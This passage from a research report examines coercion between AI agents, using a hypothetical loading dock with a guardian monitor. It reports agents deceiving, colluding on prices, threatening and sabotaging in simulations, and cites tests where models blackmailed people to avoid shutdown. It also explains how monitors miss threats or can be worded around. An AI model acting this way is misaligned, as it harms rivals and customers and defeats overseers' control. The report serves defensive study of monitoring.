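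By the test suggested earlier, this extortion is probably better understood as a model of very hard bargaining than of coercion. B has no right to A's good data, and the worst A does is stop cooperating, which amounts to refusing to trade. A guardian would also struggle to identify this extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the definition requires a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. A guardian that had watched fifty trades could only estimate those probabilities roughly.

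When strategies compete in a population and the successful ones spread, extortion earns less as it becomes more common, because two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. Adami and Hintze demonstrated this weakness with a related zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the other player's score at 2. They matched it against "Pavlov", which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant player won every direct contest, by about 2.45 points to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 points from one another, while zero-determinant players earn only 2 among themselves. Pavlov drove the zero-determinant players to extinction from every starting mixture the researchers tried, even when Pavlov players were only 10 per cent of the population.

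The strategies that last are more forgiving. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) finds that "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which forgive a partner that defects, dominate in all but the smallest populations. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) considers players who take turns instead of moving at once, which is closer to how agents exchange messages. In that setting, copying the partner's last move is an efficient defence against extortion. The evidence from human players is less clear. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that the one earlier laboratory study found generosity more profitable, but disputes that finding, partly because the participants may have had too little opportunity to learn.

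Three exceptions seem relevant to AI agents. In very small populations, of up to about ten players in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, extortion survives because beating one's neighbour matters more than scoring well. A loading dock could easily have fewer than ten regular users. When two separate populations interact, extortion also does well in the one that adapts more slowly, because its extortioners never meet each other and the faster population learns to accommodate them. In one of Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, modelled on host animals and the microbes inside them, the slow-changing hosts got more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. A fleet of agents whose owner almost never updates them might have the same advantage over agents that learn from every deal, though nobody has shown this for language models.

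The remaining exception is when coercive players can recognise one another. Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant players that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else can be stable. In their example, such players would take over from constant defectors if they started with more than 20 per cent of the population. Agents built on the same model might be able to recognise one another. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because the other players will evolve to counteract the recognition.

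### Pointing the threat at something harmless

Extortion takes time to die out in a population of agents, and B's owner may want protection sooner. Programming B to refuse every demand is risky if A has also committed to carrying out its threats. A less confrontational precaution is to give B a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant only to attract threats, so that a threat that is carried out does no real damage.

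Suppose B's owner instructs B to treat A's burning a small sum of its own money, worth 1 point to A, as exactly as bad as a false report. A can now threaten to burn the money instead. A would still lose 1 point by carrying out this threat, and the threat has the same effect on B's decision. If B gives in, it still hands over 4 points. If B refuses and A burns the money, B's owner loses nothing, whereas the owner would have lost 10 points from a false report.

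The surrogate goal therefore doesn't make coercion less profitable. A collects its 4 points just as often, and B's owner gains only when threats fail. A therefore has no reason to resist the surrogate goal, but it does have reason to resist a policy of never giving in. However, A must believe that B cares as much about the burning as about the report. A also has no positive reason to switch. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but warn that this could backfire if the threatener fails to notice the surrogate goal.

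At the dock, a surrogate goal would also cause the guardian to miss some threats. Suppose A threatens to burn its own money unless B gives up slots. B has no right to stop A from doing so, so refusing leaves B and its owner at the baseline, and G would not classify the proposal as coercion. The owner might accept that, having invited such threats, but B would still lose slots to an agent that has learned how to pressure it.

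Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal. With the help of GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, including one in which a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's answer to a scenario 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. A successful method would make the model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

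They compared several methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired answers. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Because the last prompt doesn't include the original message, the model can't refuse on the grounds that burning money harms nobody.

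Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and the three-step method came a close second. The plain prompt did much worse. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. An agent that took the surrogate goal too seriously might, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes, so the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning although nobody was making a threat. The three-step method shifted the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The plain prompt shifted them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing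 first, and by more than 10 when it didn't.

These results bear directly on coercion, but they cover only how targets respond to threats. No threatening agent took part, so the study doesn't show that one would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. The targets could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to negative advertising with its own advertising. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

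Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. These are commitments that replace one game with another that has the same strategic structure but better results for everyone, so the parties can accept them without first agreeing on who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) constructs them for agents that act through programs. When two programs would otherwise clash wastefully, the agents "renegotiate" to a result that is at least as good for both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds other tools, including commitments to destroy or transfer some of one's own payoff and insurance-like contracts with an outside party, and reports that these substantially outperform earlier methods in its experiments. All of these methods require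 agents to make binding commitments that others can check. The dock's owner could help by providing a place to register such commitments, even if G never punished anyone.

### How often G has to catch A

Now let G intervene. Assume that A's threat is credible, so that B would give in. G detects the threat with probability q. If it does, it blocks the transfer and makes A pay a fine of F points. With probability 1 − q, A gets its 4 points. Threatening therefore earns A

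4(1 − q) − qF

on average, against 0 for leaving B alone. This is positive only when q is below 4/(4 + F). For F = 6 the threshold is 4/10, so a guardian that catches more than 40 per cent of threats makes them unprofitable. With a fine of 16 points, catching 20 per cent would do, and with a fine of 36, 10 per cent.

If G blocks transfers but imposes no fine, the threshold rises to 1. A then loses nothing by trying, and it keeps trying as long as G misses anything at all. Blocking protects B in the cases G detects, but it doesn't deter A. (Fines are only one way to impose a cost, and other sanctions would enter the formula in the same place.)

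The threshold also depends on how much a successful threat is worth, which may be more than 4 points. If giving in once leads B to give in twice more, a successful threat earns A 12 points, and a fine of 6 deters A only if G catches more than two-thirds of its threats. A guardian tuned to the value of a single slot would therefore underestimate A's incentive to make threats.

False positives, where G flags acceptable behaviour, raise the threshold as well. Suppose G mistakes one ordinary request in ten for a threat and fines the sender 6 points. An honest A then loses an average of 0.6 points per request. This makes threatening relatively more attractive, so G has to catch 46 per cent of threats instead of 40.

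G can also reduce the harm that A's threat would do to B. Suppose G misses the message but checks incoming misconduct reports and cancels false ones with probability v. B then loses an average of 10(1 − v) points by refusing, even if A's script is certain to file the report. When v is above 0.6, this is less than the 4 points B would lose by giving in, so B does better to refuse. This approach may suit the dock, because G can often establish whether B really overstayed in a bay without interpreting a veiled message. It works only if B knows about the checks, and it doesn't help against threats that A can carry out beyond G's reach.

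### A guardian that has to pay for checking

So far q has been a fixed property of the guardian. In practice, checking uses computing time, delays deliveries and annoys honest firms, so someone decides how much to check. Suppose G loses 1 point for each check and gains 5 points for each threat it catches, and that a check always finds a threat if there is one. The fine is 6 again. The table gives A's result first and G's second.

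| | G checks | G doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens B | −6, 4 | 4, 0 |
| A leaves B alone | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell in this table is stable. If A threatens, G does better to check, and if G checks, A does better to stop threatening. Once A has stopped, G does better to stop checking, and then A does better to threaten again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Its only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides act at random with particular probabilities.

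Each side must act with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing. If A threatens with probability a, G gains 5a − 1 on average from checking, which is zero when a is 0.2. A is indifferent between threatening and not threatening when q, the probability that G checks, is 0.4, the threshold from before. So A threatens 20 per cent of the time and G checks 40 per cent.

A's 20 per cent threat rate is the cost to G of a check divided by the value to G of a catch. The fine isn't part of that calculation, so raising it lets G check less often but doesn't change how often A threatens. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this in 1989, and it has become known as the paradox of penalties.

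| Fine | How often A threatens | How often G checks | Threats that succeed per 100 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 12 |
| 16 | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 36 | 20% | 10% | 18 |

For B, then, the heavier fines are worse. It receives the same number of threats and G stops fewer of them.

To reduce coercion in this game, the dock's owner has to change what G gains or loses by checking. If G loses half a point per check, A threatens 10 per cent of the time. If G loses an extra point whenever it checks an innocent agent, A threatens 33 per cent of the time. If checks find only half of all threats, the rate of threats doubles to 40 per cent, and G has to check 80 per cent of meetings just to keep A indifferent between threatening and not. The owner could also let G keep the fines, so that larger fines give it more reason to check, but this would reward G for finding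 innocent agents guilty, so how to reward a guardian is a question of governance.

The deterrence threshold and the inspection game lead to opposite conclusions about fines because they rest on different assumptions about G. A guardian that can commit in advance to checking a random 41 per cent of meetings makes threatening a losing choice, so a rational A never threatens. A larger fine helps such a guardian because it can then deter A with fewer checks. But at the 41 per cent rate, G spends 0.41 points per meeting and catches nobody. Much like A at the beginning, G has announced something it would rather not do when the time comes.

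A program can keep checking 41 per cent of meetings indefinitely, but its owner may cut the budget after a year of checks that catch nothing. The inspection game probably describes the dock's owner better than it describes G, and a commitment that binds only the software won't prevent that cut.

### What happens when agents don't calculate

Nobody seems to have tested this game on models with coercion as the offence, but Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A "solver" writes computer code or declines to answer, and an "auditor" writes one test meant to expose a mistake or stays silent. The offence is submitting wrong code. Their formula for the mixed equilibrium has the same form as the one above and, with the dock's numbers, gives the same 20 and 40 per cent.

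Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, against each other, one as the solver and one as the auditor. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7 per cent of the time partway through training. They explain that the solver had improved, which left the auditor too little reason to keep looking for errors. This fits the theory, but about 60 per cent of the solver's answers to fresh problems were still wrong at the end of training, so there were plenty of errors left to catch. The rewards also deducted 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test and gave it only 1 for catching an error. The auditor may have learned that silence was safer, in which case the result is better evidence of badly chosen rewards than of the paradox of penalties.

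Learning agents don't reliably settle into the mixed equilibrium, so the researchers also tried changing the rewards during training. A separate program repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair was doing. The share of wrong answers fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent, while it stayed around 60 per cent under both fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed on 86 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent of all problems. The researchers trained each version only once. On a second set of problems, the solver declined so often that it solved fewer overall than a solver trained with fixed rewards.

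People don't follow the equilibrium closely either. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also reduced offending more than predicted. Fines may therefore deter better than the table above suggests, at least among human offenders.

Language models could depart from the theory in either direction. In early trials for the surrogate-goal study, some models seemed inclined never to give in, so even a credible threat against them would be wasted. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones until the researchers told them not to. A can coerce such a target without a script or a reputation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, 2025) found that language models in repeated games played generously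 but retaliated when provoked, which suggests they would not be easy to extort.

The deterrence threshold applies only if A adjusts to the fine, which a deployed agent might not do. If the owner instructs A to get the slot by any means and doesn't mention penalties, A may keep making threats however large F is. A fine that G charges to the owner's account changes A's behaviour only if the owner rewrites the instructions in response, or if the cost becomes part of A's goal.

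## Do AI agents coerce one another?

The calculations about deterrence assume that A is willing to make threats. Whether real agents are willing depends partly on their instructions. Agents that threaten one another while simply trying to run a business have some tendency towards coercion, but threats made because a researcher asked for them show only that agents can make them. Neither result shows how often agents already working for firms coerce one another. In the simulations closest to ordinary business, false claims and price-fixing proposals outnumbered threats. Agents instructed to threaten have done so, with mixed success.

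### Rivals left to themselves

The most useful evidence on unprompted coercion comes from a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between the agents. Usually four agents shared one location and its customers. Each started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate, and went out of business after failing to pay for ten days in a row. The agents set their own prices, bought stock from suppliers and could send one another emails, money or goods. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and included no guidance on how to treat competitors. Thirteen models took part over 20 runs.

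A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Together they flagged 325 emails, or 12.6 per cent, as "misaligned", meaning that the email contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. False claims accounted for about 65 per cent of the flagged emails and collusion for about 21 per cent. Manipulation and threats together accounted for the remaining 45 or so, less than 2 per cent of all the emails.

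Threats may have been somewhat more common than this suggests. Each email got only one label, and false claims took precedence, so an email that both threatened a rival and misstated a payment would count as a false claim. The threat category covered only explicit threats. When one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, the classifier also found only 57 per cent of those the researcher considered misaligned.

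A more basic reason for caution is that these agents had few ways to hurt one another. They could undercut a rival's prices, which Li and colleagues treat as ordinary competition, or refuse to trade, but they couldn't file a misconduct report or have a competitor suspended. Agents at a loading dock with a reporting system would have more to threaten one another with, so the low rate among the vending agents might not carry over to them.

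If an agent's trading partner had sent it at least one misaligned email among the previous five, the odds that its next email would be misaligned were 65 per cent higher. Low stock was associated with 58 per cent higher odds, although that link weakened when models from other companies did the classifying. Models that earned more when they ran a business alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails, or to aim them at weaker rivals. All of these figures combine threats with much more common offences. When Li and colleagues broke down the low-stock effect by type of offence, they found it in manipulation but not in the combined group of collusion and threats.

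False claims were also not necessarily lies. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and their main classifier did not confirm deceptive intent in any of them. Some agents apparently misremembered what they had paid or sent. The clearest evidence of intent came from collusion.

### Agreement without pressure

In one of those collusive emails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a competitor in friendly terms that several operators had been discussing how to keep margins healthy. It suggested charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. The email contained no penalty for refusing, and customers stood to lose rather than the competitor.

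*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case among simulated sellers. From the first turn, the agents proposed and agreed on a price of 15 and talked about working together and avoiding price wars. A guardian that looked only for pressure would flag neither exchange, since all the participants seem to have agreed willingly. Detecting price-fixing requires a different rule, even if the same guardian enforces both rules.

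The vending study also checked whether agents kept their promises to transfer money or goods. They kept 57 per cent of those made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral ones. The first figure is based on only 58 promises. The study did not check whether agents carried out threats, but if they did so at similar rates, a target would have reason to take threats seriously.

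### An opponent that searches for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) let an attacking agent improve its tactics by trial and error, a chance the vending agents did not have. A program generated variants of the attacker's prompt, played each against a fixed target and kept those that earned the most. It repeated this over several rounds. Nobody told the attacker which tactics to use or labelled any as attacks. The attacker ran on GPT-5.2 and faced six target models in four economic games.

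In a version of the ultimatum game, two players split 100 points, and each loses 30 if they reach a deal. A deal therefore leaves 40 points between them, while both get 0 if they fail to agree. Before the search, the attacker averaged 20 to 22 points against each target, about half of what was available. Afterwards it averaged between 39 and 65. It earned 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest target, by taking 95 of the 100 points. The target received 5 points and ended with a net loss of 25, when it could have refused the deal and lost nothing.

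The attacker's messages mostly relied on urgency, invented rules and false technical explanations, although a target that accepts such terms looks like a victim of coercion. In one message, the attacker claimed that a player's real earnings were the total minus the player's share, so a smaller share was better. In an auction, it posed as an official and warned that the system would treat any bid above 3 as a violation and reset it to 0. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label clusters of messages, and the label for the cluster containing this warning includes "threat of penalty", but by the test suggested earlier, an invented penalty like this is deception.

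The search unsurprisingly found few real threats, because the worst an attacker could do in the ultimatum game was refuse to agree. That left the target with 0 points, more than it got from many of the deals it accepted. The experiment shows that pressure to earn more can produce deception nobody asked for, but it didn't test attackers that could also file reports or damage a rival's reputation. With those options, the same search could presumably discover threats, provided they earned more than lies.

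The targets were fairly easy to help. The researchers picked the games with the worst losses, had each target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. GPT-OSS-120B then gained an average of 7 points against the same attacker. B's owner could protect B similarly, though a new attacker might find tactics that the rules don't cover.

### Scenarios that invite threats

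Some experiments put a model in a role where threats are a normal move, without telling it to coerce anyone. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played rival nuclear powers in a series of crises. They used nuclear threats and attacks, but opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions and 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear weapons. More often, opponents escalated in return. The few successes came when the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through.

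This fits the earlier point about credibility. It also suggests that B could answer A's false report with one of its own. If they retaliate like the models in the war game, they could do each other and their owners a lot of damage without either gaining a slot.

The wording of a scenario can change behaviour considerably. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute between allied states over the sovereignty of Greenland. Under a neutral prompt, 10.7 per cent of their actions were escalatory. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt framed the situation in terms of coercion, but was 10.9 per cent when the prompt emphasised the basic norms of international law that no state may override.

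Not all of that escalation was coercive. The paper attributes part of the effect to something like reciprocal anger at being coerced, so some of the models may have been retaliating. A state's leader in a fictional crisis also has a very different job from a delivery agent. Still, the result gives A's owner a reason to be careful with language, because describing the dock as a battle for territory might make the agent more aggressive even if the owner never mentions threats.

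The best-known unprompted threats by language models had human targets. Smith and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which models in fictional companies used blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. These tests show that a model with a goal and compromising information can threaten someone without being told to. But people can feel shame or fear for their careers, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a threat would influence another agent.

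### Agents told to coerce

Smith and colleagues say they were the first to study coercion between AI agents specifically. Their experiment with two scheduling assistants comes closest to the dispute at the dock. In the comparison runs, the first assistant was instructed to negotiate fairly and got its preferred slot 2.7 per cent of the time. In other runs, it was instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce the second assistant.

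| Instruction to the first assistant | Got its preferred slot | No meeting scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

When told to coerce, the first assistant thus got its preferred slot about half the time, but almost as often the two assistants scheduled no meeting. The researchers scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable compromise as 0.5, and a costly slot or no meeting as 0. Coercion averaged about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 an assistant would get by always accepting a compromise. Most of the failures to schedule a meeting came when the second assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, while the first assistant held out for its preferred slot. The failure rate may be slightly too high because the coercion runs allowed only 8 turns instead of 12.

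The 53.5 per cent doesn't measure the success of threats as such. Two of the six models in the coercing role were Claude models, and across all the environments in the study these made a threat in only 21 of 4,461 runs. A large share of the runs in the last row of the table therefore probably contained no threat at all, just an assistant that pushed hard or ignored its instructions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that each set of runs measures the effect of an instruction, not of a single technique. (Their tests against overseer agents, which approve or reject requests, found weaker and less consistent effects of coercion.)

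The scheduling game also had only two participants, so it can't show what a threatening agent does to a group. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, placed such an agent in a group of four that shared a limited resource. In the main scenario, the agents fish from the same stock over 12 monthly rounds. They discuss their plans and then each decide how much to catch. If they take too much, the stock collapses.

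The threatening agent announced that it would catch 25 units every month and would empty the stock if anyone opposed it. Its instructions were to refuse negotiation and escalate when challenged. Before the game, a separate model drafted five plans for it. Other components discarded the unsuitable ones, chose the best by criteria such as expected gain and persuasiveness, and adjusted that plan after each round. The experiment therefore tested a well-prepared coercer and did not measure how often one would appear unprompted.

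Four cooperative agents running on GPT-4.1-mini kept the stock going for all 12 rounds. When the group included a threatening agent, the system's health score fell from 100 to 20. In two other scenarios, involving sheep and pollution, it fell by 85 and 84 per cent. The exact scores are hard to interpret. The score is supposed to average five measures, including survival time and inequality. For groups with an uncooperative GPT-4.1-mini agent, the paper's averages for those measures appear to give a score of about 44, but the paper reports 16.6. Survival times are easier to interpret. Groups running on this model lasted an average of 5.2 rounds across the six kinds of uncooperative behaviour tested, and survival times under threats were in the middle of the six.

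The threats probably did less of the damage than the fishing. A merely greedy agent, whose sample plan also called for 25 units a month until the stock ran low, made the system collapse even sooner. In the cooperative runs, each agent caught an average of 10 units a month, or 40 in total. If the other three had cut their catch to 5 units each, the total would still have been 40 and the stock could presumably have lasted. The collapse suggests that they didn't yield that far, or that they resisted and the threatening agent emptied the stock as it had threatened to. The experiment shows that the group suffered, but it doesn't show that any agent complied, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't report how the others changed their catches in response.

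### What each study counts as a threat

These studies also define threats differently. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts as a threat any message in which an agent indicates that it will worsen its opponent's bargaining position unless the opponent changes course. Its example is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, includes ultimatums in its label for threatening language. In its example, an agent says that unless its partner gives way, it will take all of a shared resource, leaving both sides with nothing.

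Both studies' definitions of a threat exclude mere warnings, as the guardian's test does, but neither definition depends on what the target is entitled to. At the dock, a refusal to trade unless B lowers its price could count as a threat under the driving study's definition but as hard bargaining under the guardian's test. The vending study, by contrast, required an explicit threat of harm. A difference in threat rates between studies could therefore be due more to their definitions than to how the agents behaved.

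AI agents may not distinguish threats the way people would. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models tell threats from offers, though it doesn't examine how well models can use either. Oesterheld and colleagues found that some of their models gave in to pointless threats. They put examples of threats to ignore into a prompt, including a protester who threatens to stop watering his own houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product line, and a restaurant customer who threatens to destroy his own meal unless he is given $10,000. A test that includes only serious threats would not show whether a model gives in to pointless ones.

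### Agents in real use

All of these experiments were simulations, and none documents coercion between deployed agents, so their rates shouldn't be read as estimates for real workplaces. Smith and colleagues don't consider the punitive tools they gave their coercing agents especially realistic where the stakes are high. They also note that models may recognise a test. A model that does could behave better than usual because of its safety training, or worse because it can tell that nobody will be hurt.

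In real deployments, it would also be harder to tell whether an agent had been instructed to coerce another. Li and colleagues could search archived instructions for mentions of deception or collusion, and found none in the 52 files their software could read. At the dock, the instructions to A and B belong to two competing firms, and a firm that had told its agent to make threats would have little reason to hand them over. G could establish from the messages and the booking record that A had coerced B without knowing whether A's owner had asked for it. Firms that deploy agents could keep those instructions with the message logs so that an investigator could later compare the two.

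## How can a guardian agent detect coercion, and how well do such monitors work?

Without A's instructions, G has to rely on what passes through the dock's own systems, such as messages, bookings and reports. Researchers have built several kinds of monitor that judge such traffic, but the main tests covered sabotage, planted instructions, leaks of private data and honest mistakes, not coercion. Some of the results probably apply to threats too, but others probably don't.

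### What G can observe

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor's input as a series of events, each with a type, sender, receiver, content and context. For example, "A asks B for the eight o'clock slot" would be one event, and "A files a misconduct report against B" would be another.

G needs different evidence for different parts of the coercion test suggested earlier. A's message may contain both the demand and the threatened harm. The dock's permissions show that A can file reports, so A controls whether that harm happens. G can check the gate log to see whether B overstayed, and so whether a report would be false. Evidence of A's purpose comes mostly from its past behavior, such as a run of reports that each followed a refusal by B.

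Knowing which agents depend on which also helps G. If A controls the only charging point, its requests to B deserve closer attention than requests from an agent that B can ignore, even though dependence alone doesn't make a request coercive.

How much of this G can see depends on who runs the agents. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent "instrumentable" if its software lets a monitor inspect and stop its tool calls before they take effect. An "opaque" agent only exchanges messages with the outside. A and B are opaque to G because rival firms run them. G can read the report that A files through the dock's system, but it can't watch A draft the report or look up B's other customers.

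A monitor's position in the system also affects what it can do. Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose spreading several monitoring agents, or sentinels, across a system. A sentinel can sit beside a single agent and check whatever that agent sends or receives, act as a gateway that all traffic must pass through, or listen to the whole conversation without being able to stop anything. The sentinels send their alerts to a coordinator, which sets the rules and can isolate an agent.

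At the dock, A's firm would have to agree to a sentinel beside A, and it has little reason to. A gateway in the dock's own message system is a more natural choice. It delays every message slightly, but it can stop a threat before B reads it. This matters more for coercion than for many other offences, because a threat can start to work as soon as the target knows about it. A listener that raises an alarm a minute later is too late to keep the threat from B, although G may still have time to act before B hands over the slot.

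### Judging one action at a time

The simplest monitor asks a language model whether each action breaks a rule. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared such a monitor with a guardian agent that also kept a history of earlier events. In one test, several agents repaired different faults in the same software, and one of them had secret instructions to sabotage it. The sabotage succeeded in 72 per cent of runs without a defence and in 12 per cent with either the monitor or the guardian.

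The monitor ran on GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the GPT-5.4 behind the saboteur, so a small monitor can be useful against a more capable agent. Simply warning the agents to watch for suspicious changes had no measurable effect. Giving the monitor the history didn't improve on the simple version, presumably because the sabotage was already detectable from single actions.

An explicit threat is also contained in a single message, so a monitor like this would plausibly catch "Give me the slot or I'll file a false report." Most threats would be harder to judge. Sabotaged code is harmful in any context, but "Give me the slot or I'll report you" breaks the rule against coercion only if the report would be false. A monitor without access to the gate log would have to guess whether it was. Hagag and colleagues also used fixed attack scripts, which they say probably makes the defences look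 better than they are. A's owner, by contrast, could rewrite A's instructions whenever G blocked a threat.

An earlier experiment comes closer to coercion in one respect, because the hostile agent had to manipulate another agent into acting for it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five simulated settings, including a travel-booking service and a small software company. They gave the hostile agent a harmful goal that it couldn't carry out itself, such as sending an unauthorised message, and it had to pursue that goal while appearing to do its normal job.

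The researchers then added a guardian that read the messages between agents and ended the whole episode once it judged an agent hostile. Attacks became less successful with all four models they tested.

| Model behind the agents | Attack success without a guardian | Relative reduction with a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7% | 55.1% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 29.9% |
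| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 26.7% |

For GPT-4.1, a reduction of 26.7 per cent still leaves a success rate of roughly 55 per cent. These rates are high partly because the researchers let each agent in a group play the hostile role in turn and counted a success if any of them managed it. A single attempt from one position succeeded less often.

For every model, one of the two settings where the guardian had the least effect was a debate in which the agents had no tools and could only argue. Reductions there ranged from about 10 to 33 per cent. Manipulation may be harder to recognise without a suspicious tool request. If so, G might also struggle with a veiled threat, which consists only of words until A files something.

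The guardian didn't seem to disrupt harmless work. A language model rated the agents' plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, over 500 harmless episodes in each setting. If the guardian had often ended such episodes by mistake, the ratings would presumably have fallen.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when coercion is rare. Suppose the agents at the dock exchange 10,000 messages, of which 100 are coercive, and G catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

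| | G flags it | G lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other messages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

G raises 585 alarms, of which only 90, or about 15 per cent, are correct. This is called the base-rate problem. Harmless messages are so numerous that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than nearly perfect detection of coercive messages produces correct ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were coercive, 9 of about 509 alarms would be correct, or less than 2 per cent. Coercion could well be that rare, given how few threats the agents in the vending-machine simulation sent.

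Catching more of the coercive messages would do little to make G's alarms more reliable. If G caught all 100, only 100 of its 595 alarms, or 17 per cent, would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct at its current detection rate, G would have to cut its false positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

False positives also accumulate over a job. If arranging a delivery takes 30 messages and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false flag, G will flag at least one message in 79 per cent of honest deliveries. Similarly, in tests by Hagag and colleagues, the simple monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 per cent of harmless tasks. If those tasks had involved 30 actions each, independent errors at a rate of only about 1.1 per cent per action would have produced that result.

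The wrongly blocked agents mostly tried again and completed their tasks about as well as before. At a dock, however, an agent whose message G holds back might lose the slot before it can send another. If honest agents can retry, A can too, and it may find a wording that gets through. Hagag and colleagues could remove the false blocks by making the monitor less sensitive, but sabotage then succeeded in 30 per cent of runs instead of 12.

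G could run a second check on the messages it flags. Suppose a second monitor has the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes. Of the 585 flagged messages, it would flag 81 of the 90 coercive ones and about 25 of the 495 others. About 76 per cent of the remaining alarms would then be right, but G would miss 19 coercive messages instead of 10. Two monitors that run on the same model and read the same message would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better for the second check to use different evidence, for example by comparing the threatened report with the gate log.

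The base-rate problem also makes some impressive test results nearly useless. Gosmar and Dahl sent 162 attacks into a conversation between three travel-planning agents, trying to override instructions, extract secrets or elicit invented facts. The sentinel agent monitoring the conversation detected all of them. But the test contained no harmless messages, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored 100 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure false positives.

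A proper test of a coercion monitor needs to include harmless messages that look like threats, such as a warning about a fine, a refusal to lend a forklift or a demand for a very high price. A monitor that misjudges 5 per cent of ordinary messages could easily misjudge half of these.

### Writing down what each agent may do

A monitor may raise fewer false alarms if it is given a description of what each agent is supposed to do. In MAS-Guard, the system's owner writes a charter for every agent. The charter describes the agent's role, the message formats it accepts, the content and topics it must avoid, and the tasks within its scope. Separate rules specify which agents may contact which others.

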